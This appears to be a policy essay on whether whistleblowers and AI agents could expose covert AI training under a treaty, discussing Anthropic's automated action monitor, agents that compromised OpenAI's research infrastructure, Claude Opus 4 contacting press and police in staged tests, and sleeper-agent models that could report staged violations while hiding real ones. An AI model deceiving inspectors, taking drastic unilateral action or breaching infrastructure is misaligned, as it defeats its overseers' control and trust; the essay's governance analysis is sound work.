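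Anthropic already relies on software for most of this oversight. In August, it had about 30,000 agents doing research and engineering at any one time, and an automated monitor checked every action before the agent carried it out. A separate system flagged roughly 100,000 records of agent activity a week for further automated review, which passed about 50 on to people. A commercial developer has good reason to work this way, since people couldn't read all the records. But a covert project that copied the arrangement could run tens of thousands of agents with only a handful of human overseers.

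Davidson and colleagues describe systems that surpass the best human experts, and say the risks depend on capabilities far beyond those of 2025. Agents that need help with half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks they complete successfully do not fit that description. The argument therefore applies better to the 2030s than to the companies that Anthropic and OpenAI described in 2026.

Automation could also, for a time, increase the number of former employees who know what the project was doing when they left. Mordechai Vanunu had lost his job before he went to the press. A government could avoid this by keeping redundant staff on the payroll, or by never hiring people for jobs that would later be automated.

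Outside evaluators could also add to the number of people who know what a company is doing. Anthropic plans to embed people from several independent organisations to verify its safety practices and report incidents, with access comparable to that of its own risk assessment teams. These evaluators would know a great deal about the company, but their careers would not depend on it.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic, which had the right to remove confidential information, removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR kept the right to disclose the removal and to say whether its findings depended on the missing material. Evaluators working for a treaty could have a similar arrangement, under which they confirm or deny a violation and keep the methods secret. They would be most useful if a state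 hid a prohibited run inside an ordinary company, since an undeclared site would have no evaluators.

### AI systems as reporters

Baker and colleagues suggest training automated engineers to report illegal work. If developers succeeded, automation would replace each lost human witness with several artificial ones, which have no family to threaten or equity to lose. Davidson and colleagues also want developers to train research systems to refuse to help anyone bypass security or insert a hidden loyalty into a model.

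Some evidence suggests that models will report wrongdoing. In May 2025, Anthropic disclosed that Claude Opus 4 often took drastic steps, including emailing the press and law enforcement, in tests that staged misconduct by users. It did this when it had command-line access and instructions that encouraged it to act boldly. Anthropic warned that this behaviour could misfire if the model had incomplete or misleading information. These tests are weak evidence of how a model would act in a covert training run, where the operator writes the instructions and would be unlikely to encourage initiative.

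Thirty thousand agents would not amount to 30,000 independent insiders, because copies of one model share their training. They would tend to recognise the same violations and miss the same ones, and a developer who retrained the model to keep quiet would silence all of them at once. If each agent instead had an independent disclosure rate of 0.00116 a year, the project would have about a 95 per cent chance of exposure within a month.

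False reports would be a serious problem too. Anthropic's monitor analysed more than a billion agent decisions in August and blocked about one in 47,000. If agents under a treaty wrongly reported a violation in one decision out of a million, the treaty agency would receive over 1,000 false reports a month from a single company. MIRI's treaty would let a country refuse challenge inspections after the first 20 in a year. The agency would have to sort the reports with other AI systems, or accept only reports with checkable facts such as chip counts and dates.

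The main objection is that a developer can remove the reporting behaviour or leave it out. Davidson and colleagues describe how a chief executive could do this without anyone else having to know. If AI systems build the next generation of models, the executive could order them to make that generation secretly loyal to the executive, and it could then do the same to the generation after it.

Inspectors could stage violations to test whether declared models report them. But Davidson and colleagues cite experiments in which researchers built "sleeper agents", models that hide their true goals until they can act on them. A model could in principle report every staged violation and ignore a real one. Inspectors would have more reason to trust the model if they could also examine its training data and code.

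An agent also needs a way to contact someone outside. After OpenAI discovered in July 2026 that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, it shut down the service that ran their training environments, restored it with significant additional restrictions, and expanded its monitoring. Measures that stop an agent from attacking another company's computers would usually also stop it from writing to a treaty body. An agreement could require one narrow, fixed channel from each declared data centre to the inspectors, but the operator of an undeclared data centre would not install one.

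AI agents could even make human whistleblowers easier to catch. An engineer who asks an agent how long a training run lasted, or how many chips it used, leaves a written record with the employer. Monitoring systems that search such records for dangerous behaviour by agents could also flag employees who ask unusual questions.

### Whether the method will still work when an agreement exists

OpenAI aims to build an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Fortune (2026) describes this as a system that could set its own research questions and run experiments with less human input. In May 2026, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark put the chance that an AI model will fully train its successor by the end of 2028 at more than 60 per cent (Axios, *Behind the Curtain*, 2026). Both companies benefit if people believe these forecasts, and neither forecast specifies how many employees would remain. The evidence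 that OpenAI met its earlier goal also comes from its own measurements.

If the forecasts are roughly right, researchers could become much less useful as witnesses in about two years. A whistleblower programme might take less than a year to start, according to MIRI's earlier assessment, but only once governments had agreed to one. The broader tools for an agreement are further off. Clark reports that about 1,300 employees of the major Western AI laboratories signed a statement asking the United States to support an international effort to "develop the technical and governance tools needed" to pace automated AI development, which implies that these tools do not yet exist.

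The statement is mildly encouraging about insiders' willingness to speak out, since hundreds of people at competing companies signed a request for restraint while they still worked there. However, signing was lawful, and the signatories included chief scientists and company founders, so they took far less risk than someone reporting a secret government project would.

A negotiator who expected an agreement in 2027 could reasonably plan to rely on researchers, as well as technicians and suppliers, to expose violations. For an agreement signed in 2030, it would be safer to assume that a covert project needs only a small, carefully chosen research staff, and to rely more on chip records, power use and the people who build and maintain data centres. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes an Anthropic scenario in which companies of 100 people do the work of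 organisations of 100,000. At that ratio, one person could direct as much research as 300 people do today, and nobody else on the research side would have to know about the project.

Governments could preserve some of the method's value by starting confidential interviews with frontier researchers now, before an agreement. They could record who can lead a training run, which teams have worked together and where the chips are. Knowledge of training methods would go out of date quickly, but a list of people and buildings would still help inspectors decide where to look first.
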